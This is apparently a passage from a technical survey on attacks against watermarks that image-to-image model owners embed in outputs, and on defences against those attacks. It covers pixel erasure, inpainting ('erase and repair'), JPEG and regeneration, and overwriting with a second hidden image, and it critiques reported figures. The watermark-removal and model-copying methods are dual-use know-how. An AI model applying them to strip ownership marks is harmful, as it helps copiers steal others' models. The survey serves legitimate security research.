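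Training a watermarking scheme with a steganalyser doesn't guarantee that people can't see the marks. In *Can Image Watermarking Efficiently Protect Deep-Learning-Based Image Classifiers?*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined one such scheme, which hides triggers for a classifier. At 256 by 256 pixels, the marks were so visible that an attacker could easily evade the protection. Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the steganalyser with a watermark extractor and revising the training.

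### Reconstructing the hidden picture

Some attackers want to recover the hidden picture, not only detect it. Babaheidarian and Wallace (2019), in *Decode and Transfer*, attacked Baluja's system using both the original cover and the marked image. A five-layer network makes a rough copy of the secret from the difference between the two. A conditional GAN, whose generator works from a given input, then turns the rough copy into a natural-looking picture. Training penalises errors in both the rough copy and the final picture, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and results that the discriminator can tell from real photographs.

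The recovered secrets scored 25.22 dB on 30 phone photographs and 26.44 dB on 60 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. The GAN raised SSIM from 0.59 to 0.89 on the phone photographs and from 0.65 to 0.82 on the ImageNet pictures. Babaheidarian and Wallace call this complete recovery, although the typical error is 12 to 14 grey levels. The method needs secrets, covers and marked images from the same system for training, and they do not claim that it works when the sender uses a secret key.

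The attack is of little use against a model watermark, because a copier who has the cover image already has the unmarked output and can train on it.

### Moving each pixel to a likelier value

To erase a hidden picture, an attacker wants to change what the extractor returns as much as possible while changing the visible image as little as possible. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Erase and Repair*, write this as

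$$\max_{\hat{b}} \; D\big(R(b'), R(\hat{b})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(b', \hat{b}) \le \xi,$$

where $b'$ is the marked image, $\hat{b}$ the cleaned one, $R$ the extractor, $D$ a measure of visual difference and $\xi$ the largest acceptable change. An attacker without access to $R$ can't solve this directly and has to rely on general facts about hidden pictures.

Jung, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *PixelSteganalysis*, rely on the fact that hiding a picture makes pixel values slightly unnatural. They train a network called the analyser on clean images. For every pixel it estimates the probability of each possible brightness, given the pixels before it, and it also produces a map of edges. A second component, the eraser, then replaces each value $x$ with the most probable value $k$ nearby:

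$$\hat{x} = \underset{x-e \,\le\, k \,\le\, x+e}{\arg\max}\; p(k), \qquad e = \varepsilon + \left\lceil \varepsilon\, \frac{v}{v_{\max}} \right\rceil.$$

Here $v$ is the edge strength at that pixel, $v_{\max}$ is the highest edge strength in the picture, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the changes. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a pixel of brightness 100 can move to anything between 98 and 102 in a flat area, or between 96 and 104 on the strongest edge. The range is wider at edges because deep steganography makes its largest changes there.

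Recalculating the probabilities after every change took about three minutes for one CIFAR-10 picture. Calculating them only once took less than 10 milliseconds per picture and removed almost as much of the hidden image.

The usual measure of success is the decoded rate, which is 1 minus the average difference between the true secret and the recovered one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jung and colleagues found it unreliable for deep steganography, which never recovers the secret exactly. One recovered picture with a rate of 0.91 was still fully recognisable, while another with 0.86 was hard to make out, so they also compared the extractor's output before and after cleaning.

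Jung and colleagues tested the method on Baluja's system with ImageNet pictures. At $\varepsilon = 2$ it lowered the decoded rate from 0.966 to 0.860. Random noise lowered the rate about as much, to 0.855, but it also reduced the marked image's PSNR against the original cover from 31.95 dB to 31.38 dB. The eraser raised the PSNR to 32.46 dB, but the typical error fell only from 6.4 to 6.1 grey levels, so the eraser scrambles the hidden picture more than it restores the original.

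A copier could train the analyser on any clean photographs of the right kind. It is less clear whether the eraser would defeat a model watermark, because a watermark extractor always looks for the same logo and may need only a trace of it, whereas a person needs details to recognise a secret picture.

### Training a network to restore the cover

In *Destruction of Image Steganography using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Corley, Lwowski and Hoffman (2019) wanted to stop hackers from delivering malware inside images. Detectors raise too many false alarms for a company to block every suspicious picture, so the paper proposes cleaning them all instead. Its network is meant to turn a marked image back into the original cover.

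The researchers started with 10,000 greyscale photographs from BOSSBase, a standard collection for steganalysis, saved them as JPEG files and reduced them to 256 by 256 pixels. They then hid data in each photograph with four classical methods (HUGO, HILL, S-UNIWARD and WOW) at five message sizes, which produced 200,000 marked images, each with a known cover (the image before data was hidden in it). They set aside a quarter of the data for testing.

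The network is an autoencoder, which shrinks an image to a smaller set of features and then rebuilds it. The first half has a convolutional layer, a block that halves the resolution, and 16 residual blocks. The second half enlarges the result to its original size and applies two more convolutional layers. Training has two stages:

1. The autoencoder learns to minimise the squared error between its output and the cover. On its own, this tends to produce over-smooth pictures.
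2. The autoencoder then becomes the generator of a GAN for five passes through the data. A discriminator learns to tell cleaned images from real covers, which pushes the generator to restore sharp detail.

The finished network's images scored 40.91 dB against the marked images, a typical change of 2.3 grey levels. The autoencoder scored 40.37 dB before the GAN stage. Difference images suggest that the first stage only added noise on top of the hidden data, while the GAN stage removed noise from smooth areas. The network also scored 41.05 dB on a simpler hiding method that it had not trained on.

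The comparison with simpler filters is much less convincing. Corley and colleagues shrank images by half and enlarged them again, and separately applied a standard wavelet noise-removal filter. They report 9.82 dB and 9.72 dB, errors of more than 80 grey levels, which would ruin a photograph. Yet they describe the resized picture as blurry and the wavelet-filtered one as adequate. A mistake in the scale of the pixel values would explain the contradiction.

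Their measure of destruction is also doubtful. They report that cleaning changed 82% of the bits in the image, but changing a pixel by one or two grey levels flips only about two of its eight bits on average. In any case, the number of changed bits doesn't measure how much of the hidden message a recipient could still read.

A copier's main obstacle is getting training data. Liu and colleagues consider this approach impractical because an attacker who doesn't know the hiding method can't easily collect marked images. A customer of an image service has plenty of marked images but not the matching clean ones. The copier would have to build a similar watermarking system and hope that a network trained on that system's images also worked on the service's.

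### Deleting patches and repainting them

Liu and colleagues' method needs no marked images for training. It uses two weaknesses of deep steganography, which they call locality and low redundancy. Locality means that convolutional networks store each part of the secret in roughly the same part of the marked image, so deleting a region of the image deletes that region of the secret. Redundancy is low because hiding a full-size picture leaves little room for spare copies. Changing a single pixel of the marked image damages a small area of the secret around the same position.

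The lattice attack, the simplest tested, replaces pixels at regular intervals with random colours. With five untouched pixels between replacements, it made the hidden images from three hiding systems unrecognisable. It also left obvious speckles on the visible images, whose quality dropped to between 19 and 20 dB. The attack failed against a system trained with random noise.

The stronger attack repaints the whole picture in stages:

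1. It blanks out a set of squares, each 50 pixels wide, spaced well apart.
2. One network draws the outlines of the complete marked picture, and another reduces it to coarse patches of colour.
3. A third network fills the blank squares using the surrounding pixels and features from the other two networks.
4. The attack repeats this for other squares, nine rounds in all, and assembles the repainted squares into a new picture.

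The third network never receives the original pixels inside a blank square, so it can't copy them back. The outlines and coarse colours contain little of the hidden picture. All three networks train only on clean images, so they have never learned to draw the traces of a hidden picture. The third network's training penalises pixel errors, mismatched features and any signs of repainting detected by two discriminators, one examining the repainted areas and the other the whole picture.

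Liu and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of faces. Fifty students with no background in data hiding judged whether they could still see meaningful detail, such as hair or glasses, in the recovered secrets. The table shows how often they could see such detail with UDH, a system that encodes the secret separately and adds it to any cover. For ordinary UDH, the PSNR column compares the marked image before and after each attack. The average covers ordinary UDH and six versions trained with different kinds of damage.

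| Attack | PSNR of image | Ordinary UDH | UDH trained with noise | UDH trained with JPEG | Average of seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 31.76 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 35.65 dB | 97% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gaussian noise | 26.36 dB | 12% | 100% | 30% | 58% |
| Erase and repair | 30.75 dB | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Training with damage, which the literature calls adversarial training, clearly works against the same damage. It also helps somewhat against other kinds of damage, since the version trained with noise resisted every simple attack in the table. But it did almost nothing against repainting. Baluja's system gave similar results. Training it with noise helped its secrets withstand noise. They scored 27 dB against the versions recovered before the attack, compared with 5.5 dB without that training. Repainting reduced the score to 11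 dB, an error of about 71 grey levels.

Combining several kinds of damage in training did not stop the attack either. Training against repainting itself helped more, raising the secret's score to 16.81 dB, but the score fell back to 11.97 dB when Liu and colleagues retrained their repainting networks with slightly different settings.

When Liu and colleagues allowed a hiding system to make visible changes, it tinted the whole image purple, and the tint held information about the hidden picture. The repainting networks treated the tint as part of the scene and preserved it, so the hidden picture partly survived. A watermark based on broad colour changes might survive in the same way, but it would be easier to see.

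Repainting takes 7.75 milliseconds per picture in batches, while checking a picture with SRNet takes 4.39 milliseconds. Repainting 6,000 pictures would take less than a minute, so a copier might as well repaint them all without checking for a mark first.

Liu and colleagues tested hidden pictures that change from image to image, whereas a model watermark uses a fixed logo. An and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that a copier can't use the repainting attack because training it requires the service's unmarked outputs. This requirement seems too strict, because the repainting networks need clean pictures of the right kind, not the unmarked versions of the images under attack. Chest X-rays without ribs are harder to find than rain-free photographs, so a medical service would be better protected.

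### Compression, noise and regeneration on model watermarks

An and colleagues tested simple alterations on two model watermarks: Wu and colleagues' key-based mark and the fixed logo from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper. Both were hidden in greyscale derained photographs. The table shows how often the extractor still recovered the mark and the PSNR of the altered image relative to the unmarked output. Higher noise figures mean weaker noise.

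| Alteration | Key-based mark | PSNR | Fixed logo | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 100% | 32.33 dB | 0% | 34.20 dB |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 100% | 32.53 dB | 0% | 34.46 dB |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 72% | 32.46 dB | 0% | 33.66 dB |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 10% | 30.22 dB | 0% | 30.99 dB |
| Noise, 40 dB | 100% | 32.34 dB | 100% | 33.86 dB |
| Noise, 30 dB | 100% | 30.90 dB | 40% | 31.80 dB |
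| Noise, 20 dB | 88% | 25.39 dB | 0% | 25.57 dB |

The fixed logo didn't survive even JPEG compression at quality 90, a common setting for high-quality photographs. This may be because the mark lies in the finest detail, as Chen and colleagues found, and JPEG discards such detail first. An and colleagues suggest another reason, that the scheme was meant for medical images, which people normally don't compress or distort.

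The compression barely reduced image quality. Lowering the setting from 90 to 80 even brought the pictures slightly closer to the unmarked outputs, presumably because the benefit of removing more of the mark outweighed the added damage to the scene.

The lattice attack worked on the fixed logo only when the replaced pixels were so close together that the damage was obvious, and it never worked on the key-based mark. The key-based mark might have done even better in the other tests if An and colleagues had included noise in its training, as Wu and colleagues did.

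The same group's 2025 paper, *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, repeated some of these tests on colour photographs and replaced the fixed logo with Zhang and colleagues' coloured edges. It added regeneration, Zhao and colleagues' 2024 attack, in which a generative model redraws the whole image. The table gives the deraining results. The number after "lattice" is the interval between replaced pixels.

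| Alteration | Key-based mark | PSNR | Coloured edges | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 28.13 dB | 0% | 29.86 dB |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 0% | 26.53 dB | 0% | 27.57 dB |
| Noise, 30 dB | 72% | 28.37 dB | 62% | 30.89 dB |
| Noise, 20 dB | 0% | 24.34 dB | 0.2% | 25.26 dB |
| Lattice, 8 | 94% | 24.13 dB | 62% | 24.94 dB |
| Lattice, 2 | 0% | 13.82 dB | 0% | 13.89 dB |
| Regeneration, autoencoder | 0% | 32.89 dB | 0% | 32.67 dB |
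| Regeneration, diffusion model | 0% | 22.74 dB | 0% | 22.70 dB |

The autoencoder removed both marks with a typical error of about 6 grey levels. The diffusion model also removed both, but it redrew so much of the scene that the error was nearly 19 levels. On pictures from Stable Diffusion, the key-based mark survived the autoencoder in 3% of images and the coloured edges survived in 2%, while the diffusion model again removed both completely.

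The key-based mark did worse here than in 2024. After noise at 20 dB, it was still readable in 88% of the greyscale photographs but in none of the colour ones. Results from one implementation evidently don't transfer reliably to another. Training the coloured edges to survive cropping, rotation and resizing did not protect them from JPEG compression at quality 50 or from the autoencoder.

These alterations are mainly a baseline for attacks aimed at a particular watermark, such as overwriting it with a second image. An and colleagues (2026) study removers trained on the extractor's outputs. *Decoder Gradient Shield*, an earlier paper on the same threat, explains that such a remover must also preserve image quality, because the attacker wants to train a surrogate on the images it produces.

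### Training a copy on cleaned images

The percentages in both tables describe the altered images, and a surrogate trained on those images could behave differently. The 2025 paper names surrogate training as a purpose of removal, but its main experiments, like those of 2024, end with the altered images. The earlier loss argument still gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a cleaned image is

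$$\hat{b} = b + \rho + n,$$

where $b$ is the unmarked output, $\rho$ is whatever remains of the mark, and $n$ is damage from the cleaning. Under squared error, any part of $n$ that varies at random around zero averages out, but a consistent remnant of the mark does not.

In the earlier example, the pixel has a clean value of 100 and the mark adds 2. If the copier adds noise that is equally likely to be +20 or −20, the training targets are 122 and 82. No extractor could find a change of 2 in either value alone. But their average is 102, so the surrogate's best output still includes the mark.

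Adding noise is therefore probably a poor way to prepare images for copying, even at the levels that defeated the extractor. It would also harm the copy less than the PSNR suggests, because random errors in the training targets average out, as in Lehtinen and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues' tests with noisy and blurred training data are consistent with this, although half of that data was undamaged.

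JPEG is a greater threat because it treats every image much the same way. If it always rounds the mark's fine detail to zero, $\rho$ is zero in every training pair and the surrogate has no mark to learn. An autoencoder may have the same effect, as Stable Diffusion's compression stage did on some marks in Meintz and colleagues' experiments.

These methods also damage images in ways that don't average out when a surrogate trains on them. Zhang and colleagues' deraining copies scored about 32 dB. If a surrogate learned all of the autoencoder's errors in addition to its own, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, its score would drop to about 29 dB. A copy of the X-ray model that scored 23.55 dB would drop only to about 23 dB, because its own errors are already much larger. With images redrawn by the diffusion model, the deraining copy could fall to about 22 dB, though some of the redrawn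 detail would average out into blur.

A score of 0% on cleaned images doesn't prove that $\rho$ is zero, because the extractor may only need training on surrogates' outputs, as it did for ordinary copies. An owner could prepare for JPEG by compressing some marked images, training a surrogate on them and fine-tuning the extractor on the surrogate's outputs. If the extractor then worked on other such surrogates and still returned a blank for models that had never trained on marked images, some of the mark must have survived compression.

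If no trace of the mark survives, the owner has to change the embedder. The obvious approach is to imitate JPEG compression during training, as HiDDeN did, but that made the marks more visible, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it would not stop repainting. A new embedder also can't strengthen the marks in images that a copier has already saved, whereas the owner can retrain the extractor at any time.

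## Overwriting the watermark with a second hidden image, and training against it

Another attack on the watermark is overwriting, in which the copier uses the owner's own technique to hide a second picture in every image the service returns, then trains the surrogate on the results. The copier needs a network that hides pictures, which anyone can train on ordinary photographs, but doesn't need the service's unmarked outputs or the owner's extractor.

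A second hidden picture can prevent the extractor from finding the first, as an example with four neighbouring pixels shows. Suppose the owner's mark adds +2, −2, +2, −2, and the extractor measures it by adding the first and third pixels and subtracting the second and fourth. The mark contributes 8, and a smooth patch of sky, with the same value in all four pixels, contributes nothing. If the copier's picture adds −3, +3, −3, +3, it contributes −12. The total is now −4 and the extractor finds no mark, although the owner's change is still there. If the copier's picture instead added +3, +3, −3, −3, it would contribute 0 and the total would stay at 8. Whether the second picture hides the first therefore depends largely on whether they use the same kind of detail.

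### The first overwriting test

Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that their own scheme was vulnerable to overwriting. They hid the IEEE logo in the service's images, hid one of three other pictures on top, and trained a copy of the model on the result. The table gives the extraction success rate, as measured by normalised correlation (NC) and by their small classifier, before and after they retrained the system to resist overwriting.

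| Second picture | NC / classifier, original training | NC / classifier, retrained | PSNR of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 25.40 dB |
| "Copyright" | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 25.32 dB |
| Flower | 0% / 36% | 100% / 100% | 25.34 dB |
| "BIT" | 0% / 0% | 99% / 100% | 25.05 dB |

All three pictures cut the success rate measured by NC to zero. But with the "Copyright" picture, the classifier still recognised a watermark every time, so the extractor's output was evidently distorted rather than blank, and part of the first mark had survived. The paper doesn't make clear whether these rates come from the overwritten images or the copy's images.

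Zhang and colleagues call overwriting a two-sided sword because the second picture also makes the copy worse. But even the "BIT" picture lowered the copy's PSNR by only 0.35 dB, which makes the typical error about 4% larger.

To counter the attack, they trained a single embedder to hide any of ninety pictures. During the initial training, they placed it between the owner's embedder and extractor, where HiDDeN puts its noise layer. The extractor had to return the IEEE logo from overwritten images. It also had to return a blank from clean images and from images that held only one of the ninety pictures, since otherwise it might learn to return the logo for any hidden picture.

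The three test pictures were not among the ninety, so the extractor had learned more than a list of patterns to ignore. It is less clear how well it would work against a different overwriting network, because the paper gives no details of the one used in the test. The paper also does not report how visible the mark was after retraining. The copier's own extractor can still read the second mark, so both sides can claim the image.

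### An overwriter trained on ordinary photographs

Chen and colleagues made overwriting the subject of their 2023 paper. Their overwriter has a U-Net that hides a picture $s$ in an image $c$ to produce $c'$, and a stack of convolutional layers that recovers the picture as $s'$. The two train together on

$$\mathcal{L}_U = \ell(c, c') + \ell(s, s'), \qquad \ell = \ell_{\mathrm{mse}} + \ell_{\mathrm{vgg}} + \ell_{\mathrm{freq}}.$$

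The first part of $\ell$ is the squared error between pixels and the second is the perceptual loss, as in the owner's system. The third compares the two images after a Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. All parts have equal weight, and there is no discriminator.

This objective trains the overwriter to hide pictures well, without reference to the owner's watermark. The damage to that watermark is a side effect. Chen and colleagues trained the overwriter on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, randomly cropped to 256 by 256 pixels, with four pictures to hide. A copier could therefore have the overwriter ready before sending the service any queries.

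They tested it on their own reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 system, for removing rain from images and for turning photographs into 8-bit-style artwork. Before the attack, the extractor read the mark from every image in all six settings. The table shows the results after the attack, averaged over 100 images.

| Images given to the extractor | Success rate after overwriting | Mean NC |
|---|---|---|
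| Deraining, service's images | 4% | 0.06 |
| Deraining, U-Net copy | 0% | 0.01 |
| Deraining, Res16 copy | 10% | 0.15 |
| 8-bit art, service's images | 0% | 0.30 |
| 8-bit art, U-Net copy | 0% | 0.07 |
| 8-bit art, Res16 copy | 5% | 0.22 |

The NC values are so low partly because Chen and colleagues use black as the blank image, whereas Zhang and colleagues used white, which can score high against a pale logo. In the first row, the four images that passed the 0.95 threshold contribute at least 0.038 to the mean of 0.0565. The other 96 therefore averaged no more than about 0.02, which means the extractor returned almost pure black for them.

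Res16 copies kept the mark slightly more often than U-Net copies in both tasks. Chen and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. The difference may be due to chance, since they tested 100 images per setting and apparently one copy of each kind.

Going by the loss argument, a copier should hide the same picture in every image. If the owner's mark adds $\delta$ and the overwriter adds $u$, the surrogate trains on $b + \delta + u$. When $u$ is the same in every image, the surrogate learns both patterns, and $u$ can keep masking $\delta$. If $u$ varies between images, it tends to average out during training while $\delta$ remains, so the extractor might find the mark in the surrogate's outputs even though it couldn't find it in the overwritten images. This assumes that the overwriter leaves $\delta$ intact, but a U-Net redraws the whole image and may erase some of the mark. Neither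 paper separates this erasure from the masking.

### Damage to the visible image

For deraining, overwriting noticeably damaged images that already carried a strong mark, although Chen and colleagues say that overwriting reduces quality only slightly and that the loss is negligible to the human eye. PSNR fell from 30.49 dB for the marked images to 27.24 dB after overwriting, which raises the typical error from 7.6 to 11.1 grey levels. SSIM fell from 0.869 to 0.803.

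The figures for 8-bit art are harder to square with the claim. PSNR barely moved, from 32.89 to 31.91 dB, but SSIM dropped from 0.8739 to 0.6061. A misprint is possible, since the larger PSNR loss in deraining cost only 0.07 of SSIM. But the two numbers can both be right, because SSIM is much harsher on specks in smooth areas. The typical error here is about 6.5 grey levels. In a perfectly flat window the original has no variance, so if the overwriter adds random specks with a variance of $6.5^2 \approx 42$, the second factor of SSIM becomes

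$$\frac{c_2}{42 + c_2} = \frac{58.5}{100.5} \approx 0.58,$$

using the common choice $c_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2$. An SSIM of 0.61 is about what one would expect from faint texture spread over large areas of plain colour. People notice texture most easily in such areas, and the paper includes no test with viewers. On these numbers the damage is not negligible for 8-bit art.

A thief cares more about the quality of the finished copy. Chen and colleagues don't report that quality, but Zhang and colleagues report a loss of at most 0.35 dB, which is a better guide to how much it suffers.

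### Why the two pictures collide

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the images' frequencies. A slow change in brightness across a sky is a low frequency, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is a high one. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(I)$ of an image gives the strength of every wave in every direction, with the coarsest at the centre. To reduce this to one curve, they used the azimuthal integral, which *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) defines as

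$$AI(\omega) = \int_0^{2\pi} \big\lVert \mathcal{F}(I)(\omega\cos\varphi,\ \omega\sin\varphi) \big\rVert^2 \, d\varphi.$$

For each frequency $\omega$ it adds up the power around a circle of that radius, so direction no longer matters.

Chen and colleagues averaged the curves over 1,000 groups of images. The marked images and the copy's images both had far more power at high frequencies than the unmarked ones. The overwritten images had even more, with a peak between 160 and 175 on the frequency axis. Chen and colleagues conclude that this peak neutralises the first mark. In an image 256 pixels wide, the highest frequency along a row or column is 128, and only diagonal patterns can exceed it, up to about 181. If the axis uses those units, the peak corresponds to a pattern close to a one-pixel checkerboard.

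In the low-pass test, the extractor recovered the mark from none of 1,000 marked images after fine detail was filtered out. This supports the view that the extractor depends on high frequencies, but it doesn't show that the rest of the image holds no trace of the mark, because the extractor had never trained on filtered images. Removing the overwriter's peak to see whether the first mark became readable again would have tested the explanation directly, but no one did this.

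Some of the excess comes from the image network rather than the watermark. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* found grid-like patterns at high frequencies in the output of an unmarked image network, and stronger ones in images from three watermarking schemes. It attributes the patterns to the layers that enlarge an image inside the network and to the embedding itself.

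Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) had already explained why hidden pictures end up in fine detail in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, and Chen and colleagues cite that study as the motivation for their attack. The study used an encoder that turns a secret picture into a faint pattern without using the cover image, so the same pattern can be added to any photograph. The learned patterns consisted almost entirely of high frequencies.

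To find out why, the researchers replaced the encoder with a simple rule that divided the secret's pixel values by ten, and trained only the decoder. The decoder recovered the secret from the faint picture alone but failed once they added that picture to a photograph. It could undo the scaling but couldn't separate the secret from the photograph. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so an encoder that hides the secret in high frequencies makes the two easy to separate, and the decoder learns to ignore the low ones.

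For the same reason, the decoder is vulnerable when the cover has fine detail of its own. With photographs as secrets, the average error in the recovered picture was 1.85 grey levels for covers of plain colour, 3.52 for ordinary photographs and 98.33 for random noise, which left nothing useful in the recovered picture. The owner's extractor treats the copier's hidden picture as part of the cover, and that picture adds the kind of fine detail the extractor reads. The noise in this experiment was far stronger than an overwriter's changes, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

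### Training against an overwriter that learns

Zhang and colleagues' ninety-picture embedder had finished training before the owner's networks began to practise against it. Chen and colleagues let the overwriter keep learning alongside the owner's networks. With $H$ for the owner's embedder, $R$ for the extractor, $U$ for the overwriter's embedder, $w$ for the watermark and $N$ for the number of pixels, they write the contest as

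$$\min_{H,\,R}\ \max_{U}\ \mathbb{E}_{b,s}\left[\frac{1}{N}\,\big\lVert R\big(U(H(b,w),\,s)\big) - w \big\rVert^2\right].$$

The owner first adds a watermark $w$ to an output $b$. The overwriter then hides a second image $s$ in the marked output, and the extractor tries to recover $w$ from the result. The overwriter is trained to increase the error in the recovered watermark, while the owner's training reduces it.

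The actual losses differ a little from this formula. The overwriter minimises the distance between the extractor's output and a blank image, rather than maximising the error. It must still hide its own picture, recover it and preserve the visible image. The owner's side adds a penalty for any difference between $w$ and what the extractor returns from overwritten images. A frequency loss also keeps the marked image's spectrum close to the unmarked one's. Surrogate-output training then follows as usual.

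The defence depends on one image being able to hold both hidden pictures. Chen and colleagues cite later work by Baluja that hid several pictures in one cover image, though with a greater loss of quality.

In five of the six settings, the extractor then read the owner's mark from 100% of the overwritten images or the copies trained on them, with a mean NC of at least 0.99. The exception was 8-bit art overwritten directly, where the mean NC was 0.9040 and the paper prints a success rate of 0.81 in a column of percentages. This almost certainly means 81%, because 0.81% would not be a whole number of images in either a test of 100 or the full test set of 1,000. A rate of 81% also fits the mean NC if the failed images had a mean NC between about 0.5 and 0.7.

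Oddly, the extractor recovered the mark every time from the outputs of copies trained on those same 8-bit images, with an NC above 0.99. Training may have averaged out whatever varied from one overwritten image to the next, leaving a cleaner mark in the copies' outputs than in the individual images. The extractor had also been trained on copies' outputs, which would help.

The defended images looked better than the undefended ones, at 34.07 dB against 30.49 dB for deraining and 34.54 dB against 32.89 dB for 8-bit art, although extra robustness usually reduces quality. Chen and colleagues credit the frequency loss, but they introduced it together with the overwriter, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The deraining images were still well below the 41 dB that Zhang and colleagues had reached.

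The maximum in the formula covers only networks that hide pictures under the overwriter's constraints, but a copier can use other attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that low-pass filtering could still badly damage the watermark. They say in one place that this would come at a "higher cost of visual quality" and in another that the loss of quality would be minimal. Their own filtered images support the second claim, since the changes were hard to notice. JPEG compression had also erased the undefended logo, and there is no reported test of either overwriting defence against it.

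### Marks that can share an image

Outside model watermarking, hiding one mark on top of another often does little harm. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) combined HiDDeN with StegaStamp, a method built to survive printing and photographing. The decoders read 98.1% and 98.2% of the bits when HiDDeN was applied first, and 99.7% and 99.3% when it was applied second.

*Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) tested 30 ordered pairs of image watermarks. In 24 of them, the first mark lost less than two percentage points of bit accuracy when the second was added. In the worst case, adding a mark called ZOETROPE over TrustMark-P cut TrustMark-P's accuracy from 99.6% to 72.3%, where chance is 50%.

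Whether the first mark survives seems to depend on how similar the two methods are. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) used 26 watermarking methods as attacks on 32 methods. Most marks survived when a different method was applied over them, but applying the same method a second time effectively removed the first mark. This fits the four-pixel example, since two runs of one method write in the same kind of detail. It also fits the attacks on model watermarks, in which the copier's networks closely resembled the owner's. A short string of bits probably also survives better than a full-size picture because it leaves more room for redundancy.

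Agarwal and colleagues trained a watermark to stay readable after another is added on top, much as Zhang and colleagues had. Their training objective penalises every bit the decoder misreads after one of four existing watermarks has been added. With those four, the decoder's accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. With ZOETROPE, which was not used in training, it fell by 12.6 points to 87.1%.

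That result gives reason for caution about both overwriting defences, as does Liu and colleagues' experience of training against repainting. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the overwriter in their final test was new or the one the defence had trained with. *Deep Learning-based Dual Watermarking for Image Copyright Protection and Authentication* (2025) did train a separate U-Net overwriter on 50,000 of its own marked images, and reports that the decoder still read the original 64-bit mark. It attributes this to embedding in two stages.

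Several marks can also share an image without interfering if each occupies a different part of it. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) placed five messages in five separate squares, each covering a tenth of the image. Its decoder mixed up the messages at first, but read more than 95% of the bits after training on images with several marks. This helps cooperating users more than it helps an owner trying to stop a copier, because the copier can overwrite the whole image.

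### Moving the mark to coarser detail

Chen and colleagues conclude by recommending that future marks use low frequencies. A filter or a compressor can't remove low-frequency marks without spoiling the picture, and an overwriter that writes in fine detail should mostly miss them. But people see coarse changes more easily, and a decoder has trouble separating them from the scene. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues forced their hidden patterns to be smooth, the recovered pictures were markedly worse.

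A milder approach is to clean up the embedder. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* smooths the features with a fixed filter before each layer that shrinks them, enlarges them by repeating neighbouring values, and smooths the result again at the end. This removed the grid pattern from the spectrum. The marked images scored about 35 dB in one task and 41 to 42 dB in the other. When the researchers halved the images' resolution and enlarged them again, the extractor still recovered 78 to 99% of the marks, depending on the task and the picture hidden. Halving the resolution discards the finest detail, so the marks can't have depended on that alone. The extractor had been trained on resized images. The paper doesn't test overwriting.

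*ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) watermarks classifiers by using the absence of fine detail as the signal. Its triggers are ordinary pictures from which a JPEG-like step has removed high frequencies, and the model learns to give them a prearranged answer. This works for secret test inputs, but a mark in a service's ordinary images has to add something to them.

The team behind the overwriting attack took up its own recommendation in Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Low-frequency Image Deep Steganography*, whose method is called LIDS. The embedder never sees the cover. It turns the secret picture $s$ into a pattern $q = E(s)$, and the system adds the pattern to the cover:

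$$c' = c + q.$$

A frequency loss compares $q$ with a low-pass filtered copy of itself. The loss is small only when the filter hardly changes $q$. During training, an attack layer also randomly damages the marked images before they reach the extractor.

On 1,000 photographs of faces, LIDS recovered the secret from 92.6% of low-pass-filtered images and 91.7% of JPEG-compressed ones. Three other deep-steganography systems scored 0% on both. The comparison favours LIDS because the others used their default training settings. But a version of LIDS without the attack layer still scored 99.7% under a milder filter where the others scored 0%, so the choice of frequencies matters even without that layer. LIDS was still weak against cropping and resizing, with a success rate of 18.6%.

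The marked images had a PSNR of 46.60 dB, better than the other systems'. But writing the watermark at low frequencies made it more visible. When the team tested removing one part of the training at a time, the full system scored 42.82 dB, against 46.64 dB without the frequency loss, so the loss raised the typical error from 1.2 to 1.8 grey levels. PSNR probably understates the increase in visibility, because it ignores how much easier coarse changes are to see. The frequency loss raised the watermark's survival under low-pass filtering from 69.8% to 81.4%, but the recovered secrets lost their sharp edges, which matters little if the secret is a bold logo.

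The team didn't test LIDS against overwriting or on copied models. In theory, its watermark should carry over well to a copied model. With one logo for every image, $q$ is the constant addition that Zhang and colleagues' loss argument assumes, and a surrogate reproduces coarse patterns more easily than fine ones. The watermark might also survive an overwriter like Chen and colleagues', though a copier who knew the design could train a second LIDS and write in the same low frequencies.

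A constant pattern is also easier to steal. Abud and colleagues describe an existing attack that averages several marked images so that the scenes blur together and the shared pattern stands out, then subtracts the pattern. Someone copying a model already has thousands of marked images to average.

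## Removal guided by the extractor's answers, and altering those answers to prevent it

None of the attacks described so far uses the owner's extractor. An attacker who can send images to the extractor and see the results can train a network to remove exactly the mark the extractor detects.

An owner has good reason to offer the extractor to the public, because buyers could check whether a picture came from the service and a company accused of copying could repeat the owner's test. But an attacker can also use each answer to learn whether a change to an image has weakened the mark. In 2024, An and colleagues built an attack that uses these answers, and much the same group later proposed defences that alter them.

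### Earlier attacks on watermark detectors

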